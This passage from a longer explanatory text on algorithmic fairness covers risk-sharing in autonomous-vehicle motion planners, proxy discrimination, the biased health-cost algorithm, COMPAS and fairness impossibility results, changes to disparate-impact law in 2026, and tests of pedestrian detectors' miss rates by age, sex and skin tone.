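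*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the warning that a low training loss for a minority does not guarantee accuracy on new cases. It also notes that group DRO needs a group label on every training and validation example. This requirement is a serious obstacle for pedestrian detection. Li and colleagues had to add age labels to their test images by hand, and a training set is usually much larger.

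Engineers cannot always predict which group a system will serve worst. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that average training with one shared cut-off left different kinds of group worst off in two datasets. When each group had its own cut-off, the group that most often came last did so in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if four groups came last equally often. Calibration after training did more for worst-group coverage than robust training did, so retraining may not always be the best place to start.

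Worst-group training is therefore reasonable where the groups are known and labelled and the sensors record enough about them. None of these results comes from a pedestrian detector, so it is still unclear how much this training would help children on the road.

### From finding people to sharing out risk

Designers must make the same choice of objective for the software that plans a car's path, called a motion planner. Even when the car has detected everyone, the planner can reduce one person's risk by increasing another's. Moving away from a cyclist, for example, may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic.

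The table gives invented risks, in arbitrary units, for three ways of passing a cyclist.

| Path | Risk to the car's passenger | Risk to the cyclist | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Move over | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 0.5 |
| Swerve wide | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A planner that minimizes total or average risk passes close to the cyclist, who is left with most of the risk. One that minimizes only the difference in risk between the two people swerves wide, which is worse for both. A smaller move to the side raises the average risk slightly but gives the person at greatest risk the most protection.

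Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that combines such goals. It generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each path as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then looks for the path with the lowest cost, after adding terms for comfort and progress. The risk part of the cost is

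w_B × (average risk) + w_E × (average difference in risk between pairs of road users) + w_M × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w_B × (a discount for people responsible for the danger).

The weights w determine how much each principle counts. The third term, for the worst-off, depends only on how severe a collision would be, however unlikely. Harm never exceeds 1, so raising it to a power γ above 1 keeps remote dangers from dominating. A separate limit rules out any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless the car has no better option.

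The harm estimate depends heavily on mass. In the formula, when a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The estimate deliberately leaves out age, sex and other personal characteristics. This avoids disparate treatment, but the planner will therefore understate the danger to a frail person, who would suffer worse injuries from the same impact.

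The discount for responsibility raises a similar problem. A pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule gets less weight in the average, though never zero. Because the planner ignores age, a child who runs into the road could lose protection just as an adult would. The planner also gives drivers slightly less weight for bringing a heavy machine into traffic, which favours pedestrians and cyclists.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, leaving out the responsibility term and weighting the other principles equally. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each type of road user, their planner left the car with about as much risk as the selfish one did and greatly reduced the risk to others, especially vulnerable road users. The risk to vulnerable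 road users fell by more than the car's rose, but they still faced higher risks than the car did.

The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attribute to the small number of accidents and errors in estimating risk. The comparison also included no planner that minimized only average risk, so it cannot show how much the terms for equality and the worst-off contributed. Much of the benefit could have come from counting other people's risk at all.

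Newer simulations suggest that this first step matters a great deal. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compared a planner that minimized the car's own risk with one that minimized the average of the car's risk and everyone else's. In 683 scenarios, minimizing the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A third planner, which considered only other people's risk, produced the highest overall risk because it put so much on the car.

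Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the earlier planner for estimating all risks from the car's point of view. A driver with the automated car in a blind spot cannot predict its movements well, so a manoeuvre that the planner rates as safe may be riskier for that driver. Their planner estimates how predictable the car is to others and leaves larger gaps when it is less predictable. But they set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, and those road users did not react to the car. The scenarios were a T-junction, a merge and a motorway, so they provide little evidence about pedestrians.

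An aggregate objective can be much better than a selfish one and still distribute the remaining risk unevenly. Geisslinger and colleagues leave society to choose the weights, but with any weights, their formula includes only the risks of detected road users. If the detector misses a child, the formula leaves that child's risk out of the average, the comparison between pairs and the term for the worst-off.

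### Equality by making people worse off

Pursuing equality alone can hurt everyone, as with the wide swerve and the invented Detector C. An engineer could equalize YOLOX's miss rates by discarding correct detections of adults until it missed 42.47% of them, the same share as for children. It would then miss about 5,800 more adults and find no more children. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), and object that many fairness methods reach equality by making results worse for the better-served group or even for everyone. In cancer screening, levelling down would mean missing more tumours in the group that the program had served better.

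An egalitarian can reply that equality is one value among several, and that the levelled-down detector is better in one respect but much worse overall, so people who value equality don't have to recommend it. Critics ask how it is better in any respect if nobody gains. There may be an answer when people compete, since a job applicant benefits if a rival loses an unfair advantage. An answer is hard to find on the road, where making a car more likely to hit adults does not make children safer.

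Another defence of levelling down is that it gives a company a reason to fix its system. If a regulator bans a detector until it finds children more reliably, adults may lose a useful safety system in the meantime. Whether the ban is justified depends on how soon the detector improves and how many people are hurt before then.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that fairness measures can express sufficiency or maximin instead of equality. Sufficiency is the principle that everyone should have enough. Maximin is the principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible, and it accepts an inequality that improves their position. Group DRO follows maximin. On Waterbirds, it lowered overall accuracy but produced a large gain for the worst-served group, so the result was not levelling down.

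Maximin has its own drawback, which is that it gives the worst-off group absolute priority. Under maximin, a detector that missed 42% of children and 40% of adults would rank above YOLOX as tested. In Li and colleagues' images, that detector would find about three more children than YOLOX but miss more than 5,000 additional adults. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is open to an old criticism of maximin, that it is extremely averse to risk. The problem is worst when a group is hard to detect because of missing pixels, since training may then make detection much worse for other groups while barely improving it for that one.

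Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose "levelling up", which sets a minimum standard for every group. A rule might require a detector to miss no more than 15% of any group. YOLOX would pass for adults and fail for children, and making it worse for adults would not help it pass. The rule does not specify who chooses the figure, and it permits inequality among groups that meet the standard.

Software alone may not be able to meet such a standard. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* proves that when two groups differ in noise, a model can make their expected losses equal only by using new information or making worse predictions than the available data allow. A carmaker can also program its cars to drive more slowly where children are likely to be. A slower car needs less distance to stop, so it can still stop in time if it detects a child only at closer range, where the child fills more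 of the image.

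## Discrimination through proxies, and measures of fairness that conflict

Worst-group training depends on a record of who belongs to which group. Many organisations instead delete race or sex from a program's inputs to stop it from discriminating on those traits, but the program can usually still infer the deleted trait from a combination of the remaining inputs.

### How a deleted trait comes back

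Suppose a fifth of a lender's applicants belong to a minority, and the lender's program has five facts about each applicant, such as a postcode, a regular shop and a make of phone. For one applicant, each of the five facts is twice as common in the minority as among everyone else. Without these facts, the odds that she belongs to the minority are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Each fact doubles the odds, so the first raises them to 2 to 4, or 33%, and all five raise them to 32 to 4, or 89%. This assumes that the facts are independent within each group. Overlapping clues, such as a postcode and a local shop, would add less. Commercial programs can have far more than five inputs, and for a language model even a person's dialect can be a clue.

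Some of the inputs that help a program predict the target may do so partly because they track race, even if the program never works out anyone's race. In *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) calls such inputs "redundant encodings" and points out that accurate decisions often require them. For example, a postcode may predict missed payments because of local unemployment and predict race because of segregated housing. Barocas sees no obvious way to decide how closely an input must track a trait before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify using it anyway.

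Deleting every suspect input is therefore a poor solution. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus give the example of a parole program that ignores ethnic origin but counts previous offences. The count is relevant to the decision, but it can also reflect past racial bias in policing. Researchers then have to choose between discarding most of their data and keeping data they know is biased.

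The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) use "proxy discrimination" for a narrower problem than disparate impact. By their definition, a neutral input must disproportionately harm a protected group, and at least some of its usefulness must come from its link with the protected trait. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives the example of a car insurer that predicts claims from whether a customer shops at a men's clothing store.

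For example, suppose men cost the insurer $600 a year on average and women $400, wherever they shop. Half of all customers use the store, and 80% of them are men, compared with 20% of the other half. A program with no record of sex will predict a cost of 0.8 × $600 + 0.2 × $400 = $560 for people who use the store and $440 for people who don't. Shopping there has no effect of its own on driving, so the whole $120 difference is a disguised charge for probably being male, which women who use the store also pay.

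This can happen without anyone at the insurer intending it. Prince and Schwarcz expect the problem to grow as programs improve and datasets expand, because both make it easier to find substitutes for a missing trait.

### When the training target is the proxy

In the insurance example, the proxy is an input, and the target is what the insurer wants to predict, the cost of claims. The target can also be a proxy for what the user wants to predict. The program may then predict its target accurately for every group and still treat the groups unequally, as did the health algorithm that Mullainathan used as his example of a fixable machine.

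American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, software of this type scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their medical records. The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

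Patients who scored in the top 3% were automatically identified for the programme. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 3% threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

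The algorithm predicted cost accurately. At the median score, later spending was nearly the same for both groups, at $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Yet among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, poor transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients reduced the care they received. A program that accurately predicts spending will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

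The researchers used a simulation to estimate the effect on enrolment. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the next two candidates were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The often-quoted 46.5% comes from this simulation, not from a corrected algorithm. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was forecasting, which no real program would have in advance.

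A more realistic test was to train three new programs on the same kind of data, again without race, and change only the target.

| Training target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

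Changing the target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The program became better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, which is a loss for an insurer trying to save money but not for a hospital trying to treat the sickest patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced future cost as the prediction target with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The study did not follow patients to see whether the new scores improved their health. Diagnoses are an imperfect target too, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

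Optum, which makes the algorithm, called the conclusions "misleading" and argued that health systems select patients using much more than predicted cost, according to Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Doctors did make many of the enrolment decisions at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but their judgement did little to correct the scores' bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made the group 18.3% Black, a difference that chance could easily produce. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

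### Knee pain, where a better target exposed a human blind spot

The same reasoning can favour a machine when the flawed measure is a human one. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The additional pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the scale may miss something inside the knee.

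In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues, including Mullainathan and Obermeyer, tested these explanations on X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had arthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. They trained a program to predict how much pain each patient reported in each knee, rather than the standard grade a doctor would give. Among patients not used in the training, the standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the program's score for 43%. The score also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so the program was not merely recognizing race in the images.

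Doctors tend to operate on knees with worse grades, so the choice of measure may affect treatment. If surgery required severe pain and a severe X-ray, replacing the grade with the program's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The study did not change any patient's treatment, so it is unknown whether more operations would have relieved their pain. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee the program used. Its score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

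The improvement came from the training data as well as the target. Pierson's team retrained the program on equally large sets of X-rays with and without Black patients. The program's score explained about 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the doctors' grade did when the set included Black patients, and still explained 2.3 times as much when it did not.

### Two measures of fairness, and why COMPAS failed one of them

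Replacing a bad target does not settle what equal treatment means. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Courts may consult such scores when deciding bail, sentencing and parole.

In 2016, reporters at ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), one of their main charges was that Black defendants were more likely to receive a label that overstated their risk, and white defendants one that understated it. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Both findings can be true of the same tool.

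A formula that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 shows why. Suppose a tool flags some defendants as high risk. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who will in fact be arrested again. Precision is the share of flagged people who are arrested again. In a group of N people:

1. The number arrested again is p × N.
2. The tool correctly flags (1 − miss rate) × p × N of them.
3. For every correct flag, there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones.
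4. The number of people who are not arrested again is (1 − p) × N.

Dividing the wrong flags by the people who are not arrested again gives

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate).

If a system has the same precision and miss rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for them must differ. The table shows this for a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.3.

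| | Group A, p = 0.5 | Group B, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Arrested again | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Not arrested again | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

Flagged people are equally likely to be arrested later in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of the people who will be arrested in each. Yet among people who will not be arrested, members of Group A are four times as likely to be flagged as members of Group B.

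An engineer could remove that difference, but only by changing precision or the miss rate. Setting the false positive rate at 10% for both groups, with the miss rate still at 30%, would raise precision to 87.5% in Group A and cut it to about 64% in Group B. A judge would then have good reason to take a flag less seriously when the defendant came from Group B. If the engineer instead kept precision at 80% and lowered Group A's false positive rate to 4.4%, the system would flag only 175 of the 1,000 people in Group A who would later be arrested, a miss rate of 82.5%.

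### The general theorem

Many tools produce a probability instead of a flag. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for these scores, using three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people who receive a score of 0.6, 60% are arrested again, in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are arrested again have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are not arrested again have the same average score in both groups.

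All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The reason is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If x is the average score of people who are arrested again and y is the average for everyone else, then

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x).

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, that is possible only with perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0. In the example above, suppose that people who are arrested again score 0.6 on average in both groups. People who are not arrested again will then average 0.4 in Group A and 0.1 in Group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires coming close to one of the two exceptions.

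The theorem covers any method of assigning risk, so a judge who estimates risk by intuition faces the same conflict. It is therefore no reason to prefer judges to tools, though which of them makes better bail decisions is a separate question. The theorem also doesn't determine which condition to give up. Calibration matters to whoever uses the scores, because without it the same score means different things for different people. The person being scored has more reason to care about balance, since they may have done nothing to deserve a higher score than a similar person in another group.

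Better prediction makes the conflict less severe. If precision in the example rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the false positive rates would fall to about 3.7% and 0.9%. Group A's rate would still be four times Group B's, but the gap would shrink from 13 percentage points to less than 3.

The theorem is also a weak excuse for an unequal pedestrian detector. At the invented crossing, one in three people on foot and one in three wheelchair users were in the car's path. Because these base rates were equal, equal error rates were mathematically possible. A detector also only has to recognize what is already in front of it, so it can come much closer to perfect prediction than a system that forecasts someone's behaviour over several years.

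Base rates depend on which outcome is measured. COMPAS's critics and defenders both relied on records of reoffending, which police and courts create. If officers watch one group more closely, its members will be arrested more often for the same conduct. A tool can then be calibrated for arrests and still overstate how often that group commits crimes, just as the health algorithm was calibrated for cost and understated Black patients' illness. In a 2018 paper, Loftus, Russell and colleagues warn that a program can preserve this kind of bias even if it is calibrated or has equal error rates.

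### Using the protected trait openly

If hiding race or sex does not make a program impartial, an alternative is to record the trait and use it to find and correct errors. The case for this is strongest when testing the program. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the gap in illness only because the hospital had recorded patients' race, which the algorithm never used. Prince and Schwarcz suggest requiring firms to collect and disclose data on the protected groups that their programs affect.

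They also suggest statistical models that isolate the predictive power of inputs other than the protected trait. In the car insurance example, the insurer would include sex while training the program, which would learn that men cost $200 more than women and that using the store adds nothing. When setting prices, the insurer would enter the same average value for sex for every customer, and everyone would pay $500. Including sex in the training stops the program from using shopping habits as a proxy for sex. However, prices become less accurate, since women now pay more than they cost and men pay less. The method also cannot correct a faulty target.

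Cofone, another law professor, proposes altering the training data so that a program does not learn the disparity. He considers this better than either blocking attributes or passively allowing them. A more direct method is to use a different cut-off for each group when making decisions. In the example, raising the cut-off for Group A would spare some of the people the tool wrongly flags.

Separate cut-offs attract the most serious objection, which is that two defendants with the same score could get different decisions because of their race. That is disparate treatment. Loftus, Russell and colleagues point out that demographic parity, which requires every group to receive favourable decisions at the same rate, can also mean treating otherwise similar people differently, which the law sometimes prohibits. The moral objection is that the person who loses out did not cause the disparity and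 has a claim to be judged individually. Defenders of separate cut-offs can answer that a single cut-off also does undeserved harm to members of the group with more false positives.

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, trace this disagreement to two theories of what discrimination law is for. One, anticlassification, is that the law should stop decision-makers from sorting people by race or sex at all. The other, antisubordination, is that the law should stop practices that keep disadvantaged groups in a lower position, and doing so may require taking race into account. Barocas and Selbst conclude that removing prejudice will not be enough, and that the meanings of "discrimination" and "fairness" need re-examining.

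Both theories can accept the correction made to the health algorithm. It used race to discover the fault but not as an input, so two patients with identical records still received identical scores. This kind of repair is possible when the target is wrong, but not when the target is sound and the groups' base rates really do differ.

### The law in late 2026

American regulators long used a rule of thumb for disparate impact in hiring. Kusner and Loftus explain that under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80% rule", each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If an employer accepts 25% of women, it should accept at least 20% of men. The rule applies whether a person or a program makes the selection.

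The federal government has since turned against this kind of enforcement. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). That December, the Justice Department removed it from its rules under Title VI, which bars discrimination in federally funded programmes, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The departments of transportation, education and health followed in 2026, as Claims Journal, ABC News and KFF reported. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

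Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that a CFPB rule in force since 21 July 2026 expressly eliminates the disparate-impact test for credit. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that the same rule restricts special credit programmes that select customers by race or sex. The rule therefore makes it harder both to challenge unequal results and to defend the open use of race or sex in lending. Civil rights groups are contesting it in court, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports the second such case.

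Disparate impact survives in some areas because agencies cannot repeal statutes or overturn Supreme Court rulings. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to housing, according to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*. When HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed removing its own disparate impact regulations, it said it would leave the question to the courts. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to NFHA (2026), a fair housing group. Disparate impact is more vulnerable in health care because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue over it under Title VI. Enforcement there is left largely to the agencies that have now abandoned it.

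In European Union law, the Race Equality Directive (2000/43/EC) prohibits "indirect discrimination", in which an apparently neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. The directive covers employment, education, health care and access to goods and services, including housing. Other directives apply the same principle to traits such as sex, age and disability, but in fewer fields. Recording ethnic origin is harder in Europe because data protection law restricts the use of such sensitive information. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

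## Tests of pedestrian detectors on labelled street images

Street photographs don't record which groups the people in them belong to, so researchers testing pedestrian detectors for unequal treatment add labels for each person's apparent age, sex or skin tone. They use images that already have a box around each person, run existing detectors on them, and compare the miss rates for each group. These tests are cheap and repeatable and endanger nobody. Researchers have consistently found that detectors miss children more often than adults. The tests also produced a widely reported result about skin tone that the researchers later reversed.

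### What counts as a detection

Researchers usually count a person as found if the detector's box and the annotator's overlap by more than 50% (the shared area divided by the total area). Suppose the boxes are the same size, but the detector's is too far to one side by a fraction s of its width. Then

overlap = (1 − s) / (1 + s).

The detector passes if its box is off by less than a third of the box's width. Some benchmarks require a 75% overlap, which lowers the limit to a seventh. For a person whose box is 60 centimetres across, the limits are 20 and about 9 centimetres.

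A group can therefore score badly under the stricter rule even if the detector finds nearly all its members. A loosely placed box is often good enough for braking, but not always. If the box covers only the lowest 70% of a person's height, it passes the 50% rule but fails the 75% rule. A car that judged distance from the height of the box would place that person 43% too far away.

### The first skin-tone result

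Wilson and colleagues ran the first test by skin tone in 2019. They used BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and sorted pedestrians by the Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns. They classed types 1 to 3 as lighter-skinned and types 4 to 6 as darker-skinned. They kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because even the same annotator labelled very small images inconsistently. Three paid online workers judged each person in the training images, and a label counted if two of them agreed, which left 3,513 labelled people. The researchers labelled the 487 people in the smaller validation set themselves.

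They measured average precision instead of miss rates. This percentage summarizes, across all confidence thresholds, how well a detector finds people without drawing false boxes, and higher is better. The table gives the mean score for eight models trained on general photographs, not on BDD100K.

| Images | Lighter, 50% overlap | Darker, 50% overlap | Lighter, 75% overlap | Darker, 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
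| Validation set | 92.0% | 91.4% | 67.1% | 55.9% |
| Validation set, nobody partly hidden | 94.9% | 94.8% | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Training set | 90.7% | 93.2% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Training set, nobody partly hidden | 94.6% | 95.1% | 68.6% | 65.1% |

On the validation set, the models scored 11 points lower for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people when a predicted box had to overlap the labelled box by 75%, but less than 1 point lower when the required overlap was 50%. The models recognized both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. Leaving out partly hidden people did not close the gap at 75%, so crowded scenes were not the cause.

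Results on the larger training set are evidence against a general skin-tone gap. This set has seven times as many labelled people as the validation set, and it was a fair test because the models had not been trained on it. The gap at 75% overlap vanished, and at 50% the darker-skinned group scored slightly higher. A 3.5-point gap at 75% reappeared only when the researchers excluded partly hidden people. They state in the paper's main text that the disparity persists on the training set, but report in the appendix that it "did not seem to persist" and suggest sampling error as one explanation. Sampling error is plausible because the validation set had only 100 darker-skinned people.

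Wilson and colleagues also trained a model on BDD100K itself to investigate possible causes. By day, at 75% overlap, it scored 63.9% for lighter-skinned people and 58.4% for darker-skinned people. At night it scored 41.7% for lighter-skinned people and 53.2% for darker-skinned people, but the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people. Poor light therefore did not explain the overall gap, although the night sample was too small to show how skin tone affects detection in the dark.

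Counting errors on darker-skinned people three times as much in training raised their score from 53.5% to 58.3%, but it also raised the lighter-skinned group's score from 59.8% to 63.4%, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points. Weights of five or ten did no better. The lighter-skinned group is larger and so has more influence on the training loss, but these results suggest that this explains little of the gap on these images.

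### Age and sex in older detectors

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) used published results for 33 detection methods on the INRIA Person Dataset, a set of urban photographs not taken from a car. Brandão judged the age and sex of the people in the test images himself. Of the 589 boxes he analysed, 37% showed women or girls and 7% (about 41) showed children.

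Of the 33 methods, 27 missed a larger share of children than of adults, including all of the 24 most accurate. The average gap was 4 percentage points across all methods and 7 points among those 24. (The paper prints "0.04 percentage points", but the underlying figures are fractions, so the gap is 4 points.) A larger share of female than male pedestrians was missed by 24 of the 33 methods, but the average gap was only about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

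The age gap was barely statistically significant by the usual standard. The significance test treated each method as a separate observation, although all 33 were run on images of the same few dozen children. The result is good evidence that many methods had the same weakness on these images, but the gap might have been larger or smaller with other children. Only two of the methods were deep neural networks, which now dominate the field.

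The most accurate method, PCN, missed children at almost twice the rate it missed adults, but it still detected more children than the second most accurate method. A company that rejected PCN because of its age gap and bought the second method instead would have left more children undetected.

### Eight newer detectors

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, later published as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K. Four of the detectors recognize many kinds of object, and the other four were built specifically for pedestrians.

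Two annotators independently judged each person's age group and sex, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The annotators agreed closely and produced 20,115 age labels and 16,070 sex labels. For skin tone, the researchers used the 3,513 existing labels for BDD100K. The table shows the share of each group that each detector missed.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Men | Women | Light-skinned | Dark-skinned |
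|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX (general) | 12.64% | 42.47% | 9.78% | 10.50% | 5.21% | 3.80% |
| RetinaNet (general) | 14.36% | 44.33% | 10.72% | 12.59% | 8.33% | 4.44% |
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 5.24% | 26.06% | 3.80% | 4.13% | 5.91% | 3.30% |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 5.12% | 26.57% | 3.87% | 4.16% | 5.21% | 3.04% |
| ALFNet (pedestrian) | 36.62% | 53.47% | 30.86% | 32.90% | 42.55% | 43.98% |
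| CSP (pedestrian) | 37.74% | 50.42% | 33.49% | 35.25% | 61.38% | 64.77% |
| MGAN (pedestrian) | 33.58% | 46.53% | 29.76% | 30.97% | 52.94% | 54.88% |
| PRNet (pedestrian) | 44.69% | 61.25% | 40.28% | 41.62% | 59.65% | 59.44% |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.32% | 21.52% | 30.15% | 29.71% |

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20 points. Every detector missed a higher share of children than adults on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. This consistency is more persuasive than in Brandão's test because the four datasets show different children. The overall difference between men and women was 1.19 points, which was not statistically significant.

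The averages combine two groups of detectors with very different results. The general detectors missed about 9% of adults and 35% of children, while the pedestrian detectors missed about 38% and 53%. The general detectors therefore had the wider age gap, both in points and as a ratio, but they found many more children. Li and colleagues observe that accuracy and fairness can improve together, for example in daylight compared with darkness, but this does not hold for age across these detectors. Selecting the detector with the smallest age gap would favour CSP, which missed about half the children, over Faster R-CNN, which missed about a quarter.

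### The corrected skin-tone result

The first version of this study, released in August 2023, made headlines with its finding that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, by 7.52 points. The researchers have since replaced that result. In the revised version, detectors missed dark-skinned people slightly less often, by an average of 0.44 points. Three of the four general detectors (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) missed light-skinned people significantly more often.

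Comparing the two versions shows where the original gap came from. The table gives their miss rates in dry weather.

| Detector | Light-skinned, first version | Dark-skinned, first version | Light-skinned, revised | Dark-skinned, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50% | 33.68% | 4.19% | 3.47% |
| RetinaNet | 8.77% | 33.16% | 6.56% | 3.81% |
| Average of the other six | 32.2% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 33.3% |

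YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for almost nine-tenths of the original dry-weather gap. In the revision, their miss rates for dark-skinned people fell from about a third to less than 4%, while the other six detectors' skin-tone results hardly changed. New skin-tone labels would have changed the results of all eight, so the most likely explanation is that the researchers originally ran or scored those two detectors incorrectly. Switching to more powerful versions of the two could explain some of the improvement, but would be unlikely to help dark-skinned people so much more than light-skinned people.

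Two other conclusions in the first version depended on the faulty figures. One was that "one-stage" detectors, which find and classify people in a single pass, were to blame. The other was that dim light worsened the disadvantage for dark-skinned people. In the revised results, the detectors missed 47.17% of light-skinned people and 44.01% of dark-skinned people at night.

The corrected result agrees with the larger test by Wilson and colleagues, which also found no disadvantage for darker-skinned people at 50% overlap. The two tests are not independent, because they used the same 3,513 pedestrians. Some later papers still repeat the older claim. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2019 study for a 2.8% loss of precision for darker-skinned people in low light. The 2019 study found that difference in day and night images combined, and at night the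 darker-skinned group scored higher.

The correction also does not prove that skin tone never matters. The minimum box size restricted the test to people who appeared large in the image, and the annotators left out anyone whose skin tone they could not judge. These exclusions probably removed many of the people who are hardest to detect, those far away or in deep shadow. The estimate is also imprecise because the sample included only 789 dark-skinned people. CSP's miss rate was 3.4 percentage points higher for them than for light-skinned people, a difference that is not statistically significant but is compatible with a true gap of up to about 7 points.

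### Night, low contrast and rain

Darkness made the detectors worse for everyone, as the averages from Li and colleagues show.

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Adults | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 41.25% | 63.20% |

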